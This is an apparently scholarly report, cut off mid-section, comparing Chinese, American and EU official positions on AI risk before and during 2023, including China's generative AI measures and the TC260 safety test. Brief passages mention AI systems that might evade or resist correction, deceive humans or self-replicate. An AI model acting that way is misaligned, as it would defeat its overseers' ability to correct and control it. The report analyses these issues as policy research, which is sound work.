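# How China, the United States and the European Union officially described frontier AI risk around 2023

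## Frontier AI, the three governments and the risks they named before 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A company trains such a model once, and people then use it to write, translate, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at a summit in England in November 2023, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves, so a frontier model of 2022 is an ordinary one now.

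China, the United States and the EU all signed that declaration. A year earlier, they had policies on AI in general, written between 2017 and 2022, but none on such models as a class. Those general policies had already established what each government tended to worry about.

The release of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI put online on November 30, 2022, forced governments to address frontier AI. By a widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Most earlier rules sorted AI by purpose, such as screening job applicants or ranking videos. A chatbot has no fixed purpose, and the public was using this one before any regulator had decided which rules applied to it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that its rapid adoption caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in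 a law they were then negotiating. Officials in Beijing faced a different problem, because a chatbot could produce text on any subject without an editor reviewing it. In Washington, the new concern was that the United States was home to the leading companies and so bore much of the responsibility.

Governments also needed a way to specify which models they meant. US and EU officials later settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT's first version descended, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, a 3 followed by 23 zeros. A machine doing a million billion operations every second would need about ten years to do that many. The EU later set a legal threshold at 10^25, roughly thirty times as many. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is only a rough sign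 of capability. Better data or methods produce a more capable model with the same compute, and the count doesn't show what people do with the model afterwards.

### Who speaks for each government, and how much the words bind

In this report, an official position is what a government states in its own name, which excludes the views of its scientists and companies. Official texts differ greatly in force, and a speech can seem to carry more weight than a rule.

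In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets overall policy through speeches by Xi Jinping and decisions of the Party's central bodies. These are not law, but every ministry works from them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations that bind companies and plans that mainly direct officials. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, an entry in an online law database, labels the State Council's AI plan "government policy". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, writes more specific rules, usually jointly with other ministries. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) labels the provisions a "departmental rule", which ranks below laws and State Council regulations but still binds companies. TC260,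 the national standards committee for cybersecurity, produces standards and guidance. Most of these are formally voluntary, but regulators can use a voluntary standard when deciding whether a product may go online.

American presidents set policy through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies. An order can reach companies only where Congress has already given the president or an agency the power to act on them, and a later president can revoke it. Congress sets policy through statutes. For example, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which appears in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, mostly organizes federal research. Documents like the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) have the least legal force. The Blueprint's legal disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and adds that it "does not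 constitute U.S. government policy". A strict reader could therefore refuse to count the best-known American AI document of 2022 as an official position. It belongs in the comparison because a White House office published it and the administration promoted it, but it must be labeled as non-binding and not government policy.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, each adopt a version, and the proposal becomes law only when they agree on one text. Every document before that agreement is a proposal or a negotiating position.

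| | Binds companies | Binds mainly officials | Binds nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Laws, State Council regulations, rules of the CAC and ministries | Party decisions, State Council plans | Voluntary TC260 standards, foreign ministry papers |
| United States | Acts of Congress, agency regulations made under them | Executive orders | White House white papers, commission reports, speeches |
| European Union | Regulations that Parliament and Council have both adopted | Internal rules of the institutions | White papers, Commission proposals, the negotiating positions of Council and Parliament |

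Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. The Commission can regulate products that cross borders within the single market, but it has very little authority over spies, armies or weapons programs. When an EU text on AI does not mention hostile states, the omission reflects the limits of the EU's powers and is poor evidence that Europeans were unconcerned.

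### Four kinds of risk, and one Chinese word

The fears in these texts fall into four groups, three of which are social-stability, security and rights risks. Social-stability risk is harm to public order, political authority or the information people receive, including through content the state forbids. For example, an algorithm might push a false report of a bank run to the top of a trending list. Security risk comes from a rival who gains a military or technological lead, or from hostile states, criminals or terrorists who use AI, as when a foreign intelligence service automates its break-ins. Rights risk is harm to individuals through discrimination, surveillance, unsafe products or unfair automated decisions, such as a hiring program that marks down applicants with disabilities.

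Catastrophic risk means very large-scale harm caused by a model's capabilities. It can come from misuse, for instance if a model guided an amateur through making a pathogen, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

The groups overlap, and the group in which a government places a given harm is informative. For example, Chinese regulators treat disinformation as a disturbance of social order. The American commission that reported in 2021 described it as an attack by foreign adversaries. The European Commission's draft law relied mainly on labelling fakes, so that the individual who sees one knows it is fake.

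The Chinese documents are harder to interpret in English because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "AI safety" for harm caused by a system's own behavior and "AI security" for threats from attackers and rivals, so translators have to choose between the two. In the *Full Translation* (2017) of the State Council's plan by DigiChina, a project that follows Chinese technology policy, AI development must be "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an early passage and "secure and controllable" in a later one, though the Chinese has *anquan* both times. In *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an English copy of a Chinese expert committee's principles in the AI policy database AGORA, the translator used both words, as "safe/secure". The Chinese foreign ministry's own English also varies, with "safe, reliable,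 controllable" in its 2022 paper on AI ethics and "secure, reliable, and controllable" in a later text on military AI.

A binding rule that Chinese regulators wrote in 2021 makes providers of recommendation services responsible for "algorithm *anquan*". The duties it lists under that heading include checks on what users publish, user registration, ethics review, data protection and measures against fraud. These are mostly content moderation and consumer protection, though an English reader who saw the phrase translated as "algorithm safety" might expect rules about systems that slip out of control. A Chinese official's reference to AI *anquan* is therefore evidence of concern about catastrophic risk only when the context supports that reading.

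### China: order at home, restraint abroad

The 2017 plan is mostly about growth. The State Council wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020 and to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than one trillion yuan. Early in the plan, the planners said they expected AI systems to track changes in "group cognition", give early warning of trouble and so play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. In the next paragraph they said AI might disrupt employment, privacy, legal and social theories and international relations, with consequences for government, economic security and stability. They told officials to watch jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. They also set 2025 as the target date for the first AI laws and for the ability to assess and control AI *anquan*.

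The plan comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk in half a sentence on international cooperation, where the State Council undertook to study common problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The Chinese term for alienation, *yihua*, has a Marxist history. It describes something people have made that comes to dominate them as a foreign power, which is close to loss of control. But in this passage the State Council did not explain how this might happen or assign anyone a task beyond study.

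Binding rules came later and dealt with the internet. The CAC and three other agencies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, which took effect on March 1, 2022. They cover the software that decides what people see in feeds, search results and trending lists, and the definition in Article 2 already includes algorithms of a "generative or synthetic" type. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), Article 6 obliges providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 obliges them to show matching content on front pages and in hot search terms. The heaviest duties fall on services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which must register their algorithms with the authorities within ten working days of launch and undergo a security assessment. An American or European regulator of the time would have been unlikely to base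 such duties on a service's capacity to influence or mobilize the public.

These provisions go beyond censorship. Articles 16 to 22 let users switch off personalized recommendations and delete the tags attached to them. They also forbid pricing that exploits a customer's habits, protect the pay and rest of workers who take orders from an app, and add duties toward minors and the elderly. Some of this had no counterpart in US federal law. But the articles give people claims only against companies, not against the state, and DigiChina notes that the drafters removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final version. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, though regulators can also order a service to suspend updates.

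Five days before ChatGPT was released, the CAC and two ministries issued binding rules on "deep synthesis", their term for synthetic media. The definition in the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) extends well beyond deepfakes, the best-known target, and covers chatbots. Article 23 includes technology that generates text, with "question-and-answer dialogues" as one example, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on the output of "smart dialogue" services where it might mislead the public. The rules took effect on January 10, 2023.

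The regulation requires providers to keep to "the correct political direction", verify users' identities, review what users type in and what the system produces, and run a mechanism for dispelling rumors. Tools that generate faces, voices or anything related to national security or "the nation's image" need a security assessment. People must consent to having their faces or voices edited, so the regulation also addresses rights risk. None of the 25 articles deals with a model that could help build a weapon or that its operators could not stop.

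In December 2021, China's diplomats submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. It was the first proposal of its kind under that treaty, according to Zhao (2021) in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) stated that its aim was to prevent "serious harms or even disasters" to mankind. The ministry asked states not to seek "absolute military advantage", warned of miscalculation and arms races, and wrote that weapon systems "must be under human control". It asked states only to make efforts to ensure that weapons could be halted at any moment.

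Xinhua News Agency (2022) reported that Li Song, the disarmament ambassador, submitted the companion paper on ethics to the treaty's members a year later, on November 16, 2022. The Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) says governments should "bear in mind worst-case scenarios", avoid the premature use of technologies with potentially serious consequences, and make sure AI always stays under human control. The phrase about worst cases was probably milder in Chinese. It looks like a translation of *dixian siwei*, "bottom-line thinking", a stock expression in Party documents on every kind of risk, and the same sentence also mentions ethical risks. The call for human control also had a domestic source. A Chinese expert committee had written in 2021, in the version held as AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation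 Artificial Intelligence*, that people must keep the right to suspend an AI system at any time.

The ministry also used these papers to protest against American policy. In 2021 it objected to "overstretching the notion of national security", and in 2022 to the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", six weeks after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China. These protests appear a few lines from appeals to humanity's common interest. The ministry wanted China to catch up, so it had reasons to ask other countries for restraint. The appeals may still have been sincere, but China gave up little by making them, since neither paper was binding.

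### The United States: the rival abroad, the algorithm at home

American officials were concerned first with losing their country's lead in AI. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), President Trump's order of February 11, published in the Federal Register, opened by claiming that the United States led the world in AI and must continue to do so. It directed agencies to work on research funding, data, standards and training. It also ordered an action plan, which could be classified, to protect the American advantage against "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The order repeatedly mentioned civil liberties and privacy as values to protect while agencies lowered the barriers to using AI. On regulation, it asked the budget office for guidance to help agencies reduce those barriers. It gave much less space to harm the technology might cause than to the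 threat other countries posed to American technology.

A second order, the Trump administration's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), dealt with the government's own use of AI. It set out nine principles for civilian agencies, including accuracy, traceability and transparency, and told each agency to list its uses of AI and fix or retire those that fell short. Agencies should also maintain ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. The order focused on ordinary administration, such as detecting fraud or sorting grant applications. It excluded defense and intelligence, so the principles did not cover the uses where a failure could do the most damage.

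Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization act for 2019. NSCAI's *The Final Report* described its mandate as advising the president and Congress on the security and defense needs that AI created. The report came out on March 1, 2021. The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021) put its length at 756 pages. Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They expected states, criminals and terrorists to mount AI-powered cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into smart weapons. They called China a peer in many areas and a leader in some, and pointed out that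 most of the best chips came from a single plant 110 miles from the Chinese mainland. They asked for $40 billion in federal research money.

The letter also makes a rights argument, but Schmidt and Work directed it at Beijing, whose use of AI for surveillance they called "a chilling precedent". Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners urged Washington to affirm that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. That danger is catastrophic, but it would come from a decision to hand command to a machine, and even a fairly simple machine would be enough. All of this was advice, and no part of it became the government's position until the president or Congress adopted it.

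The Biden administration's main statement on AI before ChatGPT, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, focused on harms within the United States. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it on October 4, 2022. The Blueprint cited hospital software that proved unsafe or biased, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old discrimination, and companies that tracked people without their knowledge. In response, it set out five principles, under which people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system helps make decisions about them, and a human being to turn to when the system goes wrong.

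The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, regardless of how capable the systems are. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy explained that the harms occur "even with less technologically sophisticated tools". The framework therefore includes a crude scoring formula that denies someone an apartment, while a very powerful model matters only for the decisions people use it to make. The category of frontier AI rests on the opposite idea, that some models deserve attention because of what they can do, before anyone has chosen a use for them.

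### The European Union: a product that must be safe and fair

The European Commission began with a white paper on February 19, 2020, a consultation document with no legal force. It said AI could cause material harm, meaning injury, death or damage to property, and immaterial harm, such as lost privacy, limits on free expression or discrimination in access to work. It proposed strict rules only for high-risk uses, which had to meet two conditions. The sector had to be one where significant risks are likely, such as health care or transport, and the use itself had to be risky. The strict rules would therefore not normally apply to a hospital's appointment software. The paper did not cover military AI.

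On April 21, 2021 the Commission turned this into a proposal for a regulation, the AI Act. The proposal sorts AI by use into tiers:

- Forbidden practices include social scoring by public authorities, manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- High-risk systems are the safety components of products that EU law already regulates, together with systems for listed purposes in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow human oversight before they may sell.
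- Chatbots, deepfakes and systems that read emotions carry a duty of disclosure, so that people know what they are dealing with.
- Everything else stays free of new duties.

Companies that broke the prohibitions would face fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover, far more than any fine in the Chinese provisions. The Chinese provisions were in force by 2022, while the European fines were still only proposed.

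Chun and colleagues describe the Act as a product-safety law on which Parliament later imposed a fundamental-rights agenda, against the Commission's wishes. Their account helps explain the law's structure, since its conformity checks and market surveillance come directly from the rules for machinery and toys. But it understates the place of rights in the Commission's 2021 text, which Parliament later expanded. That text already named respect for fundamental rights among its objectives, and most of the high-risk uses it listed, such as grading exams, are there because they can affect a person's rights, not because they can cause injury.

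The tiers had a gap because a system's tier depends on its intended purpose, and a model that can do almost anything has no specific intended purpose. The member states noticed this before ChatGPT's release, and drafts in the Council addressed "general purpose AI systems" from late 2021. The version that ministers adopted as their negotiating position on December 6, 2022, six days after the release, had a separate title on these systems. If such a system could be used for a high-risk purpose or as part of a high-risk product, its maker would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements. The Commission would decide which ones applied and how to adapt them in a further act within 18 months of the law's entry into force. A maker could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses, in good faith, in the instructions. The same text excluded national security, defense and military uses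 from the law.

This was the only one of the official texts to impose duties on general-purpose systems as such. The concern was that such a system might end up in a hiring tool or a border checkpoint without anyone having tested it for that use. The danger still lay in the eventual use, so a model that nobody put to a high-risk use would have raised no concern, however capable it was.

### What the texts had in common

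The governments differed over whom AI might hurt, but all of them wrote rules or guidance for particular applications. Chinese regulators wrote rules for feeds and synthetic media, the American orders dealt with research policy and agency software, and the Europeans had a list of uses. No text set a threshold in training compute or called for developers to test a model's capabilities before releasing it. All three governments also wanted more AI, and the Chinese plan and the American order of 2019 describe leadership, and the rival who might take it, in nearly the same way.

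All three governments also wanted humans to keep control of AI systems. The second Trump order required a way to deactivate failing systems, the Chinese norms required a right to suspend them, and the Commission's proposal would have required that the overseers of high-risk systems be able to press a "stop" button. The Blueprint called for a human fallback. All these passages assume that such controls would work. They address systems that make mistakes and do not mention that a capable system might evade or resist correction, which is what makes loss of control a separate problem.

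When ChatGPT appeared, official Chinese, American and European texts contained almost nothing about catastrophic risk from general-purpose models, and none described a commercial chatbot's successors as a possible cause of mass harm. The two Chinese rules and the two American orders, which bound companies or agencies, do not mention catastrophic risk from such models, and the European drafts of 2021 and 2022 have no category for it. The closest wording is in Chinese documents, which refer to "robot alienation" in 2017, "disasters" in 2021 and "worst-case scenarios" in 2022. Two of these phrases come from papers that the foreign ministry addressed to other governments at a conference on weapons, and none of the three refers to a general-purpose model. Officials may have discussed such dangers in private, and researchers had been publishing on them for years.

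## China from April to October 2023: generative AI as a risk to social order

China was the first of the three governments to draft rules specifically for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code). Its earlier rules on deep synthesis covered chatbots only as one item on a list of technologies. On April 11 the CAC published the draft regulation, which was not legally binding, and invited comments.

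Article 5 of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), in DigiChina's English translation, made companies responsible "as the producer of the content" that their products generated. A company could not defend itself by showing that a user's prompt had elicited the text. Article 4 required the content to be "true and accurate" and to reflect the Socialist Core Values, the Party's official list of twelve virtues such as patriotism and harmony. It also prohibited anything that might "upset economic order or social order". Language models work by predicting likely words, and no developer knew how to guarantee that the result would be true, so the draft, read literally, would have kept every chatbot off the Chinese market.

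The draft also required companies to collect their users' real identities. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it to stop it from doing so again. Companies had to cut off users who broke the law or violated business ethics. The CAC's examples included spam, online hype and writing malicious software, the last of which was the closest the draft came to addressing the risk of criminals using AI as a weapon.

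### Two sentences from the leadership

On April 28, while the comment period was still open, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, met to discuss the economy. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), the official English account, devotes one sentence to AI. The leaders called for "attaching importance to artificial general intelligence", for an environment that favors innovation, and for efforts to "ward off risks", but did not name the risks.

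The English wording makes the sentence sound more dramatic than it probably was. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means AI that matches people at nearly everything. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, which Heide wrote for the research group GovAI, notes that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. Heide translates the sentence as saying that the Politburo attached importance to developing "general artificial intelligence". Still, this was the first account of a Politburo meeting to promote such systems.

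The Politburo had not specified the risks, so lower-level officials could. Beijing's city government did so within weeks, in two plans that were mostly about the shortage of computing power, which it called "urgent". It wanted security assessments for models that could influence public opinion at scale. According to Heide, it also wanted more research on "intent alignment", which means getting a system to do what people intend and is a central topic of research on loss of control. The city encouraged this research but imposed no duties related to alignment.

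On May 30 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the participants agreed that it was imperative to "maintain political security" and to "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence". Political security is the Party's term for the safety of its own rule. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* reported the statement as a warning about the risks of advances in AI, but that reading is generous because the text mentions AI only once. The statement also includes an instruction to officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", but this instruction concerns national security as a whole.

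The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Heide quoted Xi as calling for better "AI safety governance", apparently a translation of the same phrase that Xinhua rendered as "security governance". The context supports Xinhua's translation, because the phrase comes directly after political security and is joined to network data.

### The Interim Measures, step by step

The CAC approved a revised text on May 23, thirteen days after the comment period closed, and published it on July 13 as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They took effect on August 15. The Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (国家网信办 [CAC], 2023), lists the heads of seven agencies, including the police, science, industry and economic planning ministries. The measures are a departmental rule, so they bind companies.

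Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank can therefore give its staff an internal chatbot, and a laboratory can train a model of any size for internal use, without falling under the measures. The Chinese regulators made public use the trigger for regulation, whereas a regulator worried about what a very capable model might do would have had reason to start at the training stage.

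Article 4 contains the duties on content and conduct, which bind users as well as providers. It has five parts:

- Providers and users must uphold the Socialist Core Values. They may not generate illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state or split the country, material that harms national security, the nation's image or social stability, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, pornography, or "false and harmful information".
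- Providers must take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, from the design of the algorithm onward.
- They must respect intellectual property and trade secrets and may not use their data or algorithms to compete unfairly.
- They must not harm anyone's physical or mental health, or infringe rights to likeness, reputation, honor, privacy and personal information.
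- They must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable.

Only the first item is mainly about risks to social stability. The items on discrimination and on other people's rights resemble EU concerns, but like the 2022 algorithm rules, they protect people only from companies.

Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The CAC had used the same test for recommendation algorithms in 2022. The measures do not define the two phrases, but they would probably cover a popular chatbot, since anyone can ask it about public affairs. Because the test depends on a service's potential effect on opinion, it covers a small model with millions of readers but may not cover a far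 more capable one that a few engineers use to design chemicals.

Once a service is running, the provider must promptly stop and remove illegal content, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors may require the provider to explain the training data's sources, size and type, the labeling rules, and how the algorithm works. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

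### What the CAC softened, and why

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the April draft with the final Chinese text from 国家网信办.

| | Draft of April 11 | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative products, and services to the public | Services to the mainland public only |
| Truth of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Effective measures to improve accuracy |
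| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch | Services able to shape opinion or mobilize people |
| Users' identity | Real identity required | No article on it |
| Overreliance and addiction | All users | Minors |
| Forbidden output | Retrain within three months | Remove promptly, retrain, report to authorities |
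| Fines set by the text itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The Chinese wording of the draft's scope can also mean people who develop or use such products *in order to* serve the public, which is close to the final rule. The identity requirement was based on the Cybersecurity Law, which still applied, as did the penalties in that law and others. Regulators could also still order a company to suspend its service.

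The CAC also made some provisions stricter. It added references to the nation's image and to social stability, and a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. Ordinary users lost some protection because the final text dropped the draft's ban on companies building profiles of people from what they typed, though a new clause forbids collecting unnecessary personal information. The final text also dropped the example of malicious software and refers only to "illegal activities" by users. Overall, the CAC made the rules easier for companies to follow and left political control of content about where it had been.

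There is decent evidence on why the rules changed. Sun and Zeng noted in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that companies and legal experts commented publicly on the draft while the CAC was collecting opinions. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, concluded in *平衡与发展* that the CAC had absorbed much of this feedback and had become more tolerant of an immature technology. They thought the exemption for research greatly reduced the burden on developers, and the exemption for internal use eased it for businesses that wanted to use AI to work more efficiently. Han Kun advises such businesses, so its lawyers had some interest in presenting the rules as friendly, but the changes in the text support their conclusion.

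The leadership had also intervened. An official question-and-answer sheet, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, gives the Politburo's sentence of April as its first reason for issuing the measures. It then lists the problems that generative AI had caused: false information, violations of personal data rights, threats to data security, and bias. Chinese officials routinely cite the leadership, so the citation alone proves little. But the draft came from the CAC, which deals mainly with online content, and the final text also needed the consent of ministries responsible for science and industry. A new Article 3 commits the state to weigh development and *anquan* equally, and Articles 5 and 6 encourage work on algorithms and chips, shared computing power, and open public data. The Politburo had asked for much the same combination.

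### Ethics review before release

Research exempt from the Interim Measures can fall under another set of rules. On October 8, 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology published its *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which it had issued with nine other bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the measures would take effect on December 1. They cover universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies. Most of the text sets out procedures, such as who sits on a review committee and how researchers apply to it. The same procedures apply to AI research and to experiments on people and animals.

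An organization that does ethically sensitive research in AI must set up a review committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the organization. Researchers assess the risks of their project and apply to the committee, which normally decides within 30 days. Approval requires a two-thirds vote of the members present. For work on algorithms, the committee checks, among other things, whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It generally reviews approved projects again at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

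Projects on a special list go through another stage of review, in which the local or sector authority convenes at least five outside experts to check the committee's opinion. Jiang counted seven types of research on the list. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* identifies three that involve AI: systems that can mobilize public opinion, highly autonomous decision-making, and the deep integration of humans and machines. The April 2023 draft, as translated in China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China*, listed highly autonomous decision-making only in settings that pose risks to safety and personal health.

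That item comes closer than anything else in the domestic texts of 2023 to a procedure against loss of control. It lets outsiders examine a system during development, and it applies because of what the system can do without a human. The drafters probably had self-driving vehicles or medical machines in mind, though, since the danger they described comes from the setting. A general-purpose model that answers questions from a server does not obviously belong under this item, and the item on public opinion fits it much better. Article 29 also tells the experts to consider the state of China's technological development when they judge whether the committee has assessed the risks reasonably, so they are supposed to keep in mind the national interest in catching up.

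### The TC260 test

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but don't describe how to carry one out. On October 11, three days after the ethics rules appeared, TC260 supplied the method in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The document was draft technical guidance with no legal force of its own, but in it TC260 told companies to complete the assessment before applying to register a new service and to submit the results with the application. Article 17 of the Interim Measures had dropped the April draft's explicit requirement of an assessment before launch, and TC260's draft brought it back through the registration process. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, later described the final version of TC260's document as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

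The committee used "security requirements" in its English title for the document. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated it, chose "safety" instead because the text deals mostly with accidents.

An appendix lists 31 risks in five classes that closely follow the five parts of Article 4. TC260 based a checklist on the article and added minimum numbers to it.

| Class | Risks | Test questions per risk, at least | Filter keywords per risk, at least |
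|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the Socialist Core Values | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | none set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | none set |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful output in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | none set |

The test begins with the training data. If more than 5 percent of a source is illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company must blacklist the source. Companies also may not use information that China's cybersecurity laws block, although they are told to combine domestic and foreign sources. Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 random pieces of the data, and at least 96 percent must be free of all 31 risks. Software checks a larger sample, at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

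Next the company tests the model's answers. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering every risk, then picks at least 1,000 at random and asks the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of these risks. The company runs the test three times, checking the answers once with human reviewers, once by keyword matching and once with a classification model, a program trained to sort text into categories.

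The last part measures refusals, using two banks of questions. One bank has at least 500 questions that the model should decline, all drawn from the classes on core values and discrimination. The company puts at least 300 of them to the model, which must refuse at least 95 percent. The other bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", along with ordinary matters such as age and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever politics comes up would fail this test, so the company has to train it to give acceptable answers.

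Three of the 31 risks on TC260's list, about 10 percent, are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the nation's image, and separatism or damage to unity and stability. The whole core-values class has eight risks, or 26 percent, but it also includes pornography, violence and terrorism, which most governments restrict in some form. Discrimination is the largest class, with nine risks. However, TC260's minimum numbers of test questions and keywords give the core-values class more weight than its share of the list. The class accounts for 400 of the 1,130 test questions assigned to particular risks, or 35 percent, and 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords assigned for filtering, or 64 percent.

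The pass marks are averages, so a model can pass while failing every question on one subject. Suppose a company's bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on incitement to subvert the state. A model that failed all 50 would lose about 2.5 points and could still score 97. In the refusal test, 20 questions on one subject make up 4 percent of a bank of 500, and a model may miss 5 percent. Inspectors could still reject such a product, and a sensible company would not rely on passing this way. An average is a reasonable measure for insults, errors and bias, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers, but it would be a poor one for instructions on making a pathogen, where one correct answer could be enough to cause the harm.

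### The clause on deception and self-replication

None of the 31 risks concerns pathogens or models that escape control. One passage on such dangers does appear in section 4 of the final version of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), dated February 29, 2024. Under that section, providers should pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. They should be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and focus on its possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

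The October 2023 draft has no such passage. Its section 4 covers only the purpose of the requirements and the company's other legal duties, and no other section mentions deception, self-replication, self-modification or weapons of this kind. The clause was added in 2024, so it is not evidence of China's official position in 2023. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration by then, and the wording resembles the international discussion of that period. But TC260 did not explain the addition, and the preface lists dozens of companies, universities and state laboratories that helped draft the document, any of which could have suggested the clause.

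Companies also do not have to report on the clause, because the final version requires them to assess themselves only against chapters 5 to 8 and the clause is in chapter 4. TC260 kept the list of 31 risks and the pass marks, but turned some of the minimum sizes into recommendations, including the 2,000 questions and the 10,000 keywords. In the introduction to its translation, CSET highlighted a different addition, a requirement to assess the supply chain for chips and software. China was by then under American export controls, and companies do have to report on this requirement, which is in chapter 7. The State Administration for Market Regulation later issued a national standard on the subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025.

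### Strong tools, other uses

Concordia AI, a Chinese non-governmental group, released a study of about 160 pages on AI safety in China on October 23, 2023, according to its *AI Safety in China #4*. A forum post, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, reprints the summary. The group found that China had "powerful domestic governance tools," including the algorithm registry, security reviews and new ethics reviews, that it was not then using against frontier risks but could later. Similarly, the group found that Chinese companies' published tests dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content, not dangerous capabilities.

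The primary texts support this finding. In October 2023, the CAC could make a company register its chatbot's algorithm and explain its training data, while American and European officials had no general power to do either. It is less clear how easily China could redirect these tools toward frontier risks. The registry and the inspections would need little change, since an official who can ask about training data can also ask about tests for weapons knowledge. The TC260 test would need different kinds of questions and a much stricter pass mark. China would also have to end the exemption for unreleased models or have the ethics committees cover them. A national AI law could have made all these changes, and the State Council had put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. Independent experts had written the draft then in circulation, so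 it was not an official position.

### Was it only about censorship?

Much of the evidence supports the common but simplified view that China's position in 2023 was about censorship. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, say the Interim Measures target the risks of public-facing services, particularly those from information content. The strictest procedure applies to services that can influence public opinion, and the National Security Commission mentioned AI alongside political security.

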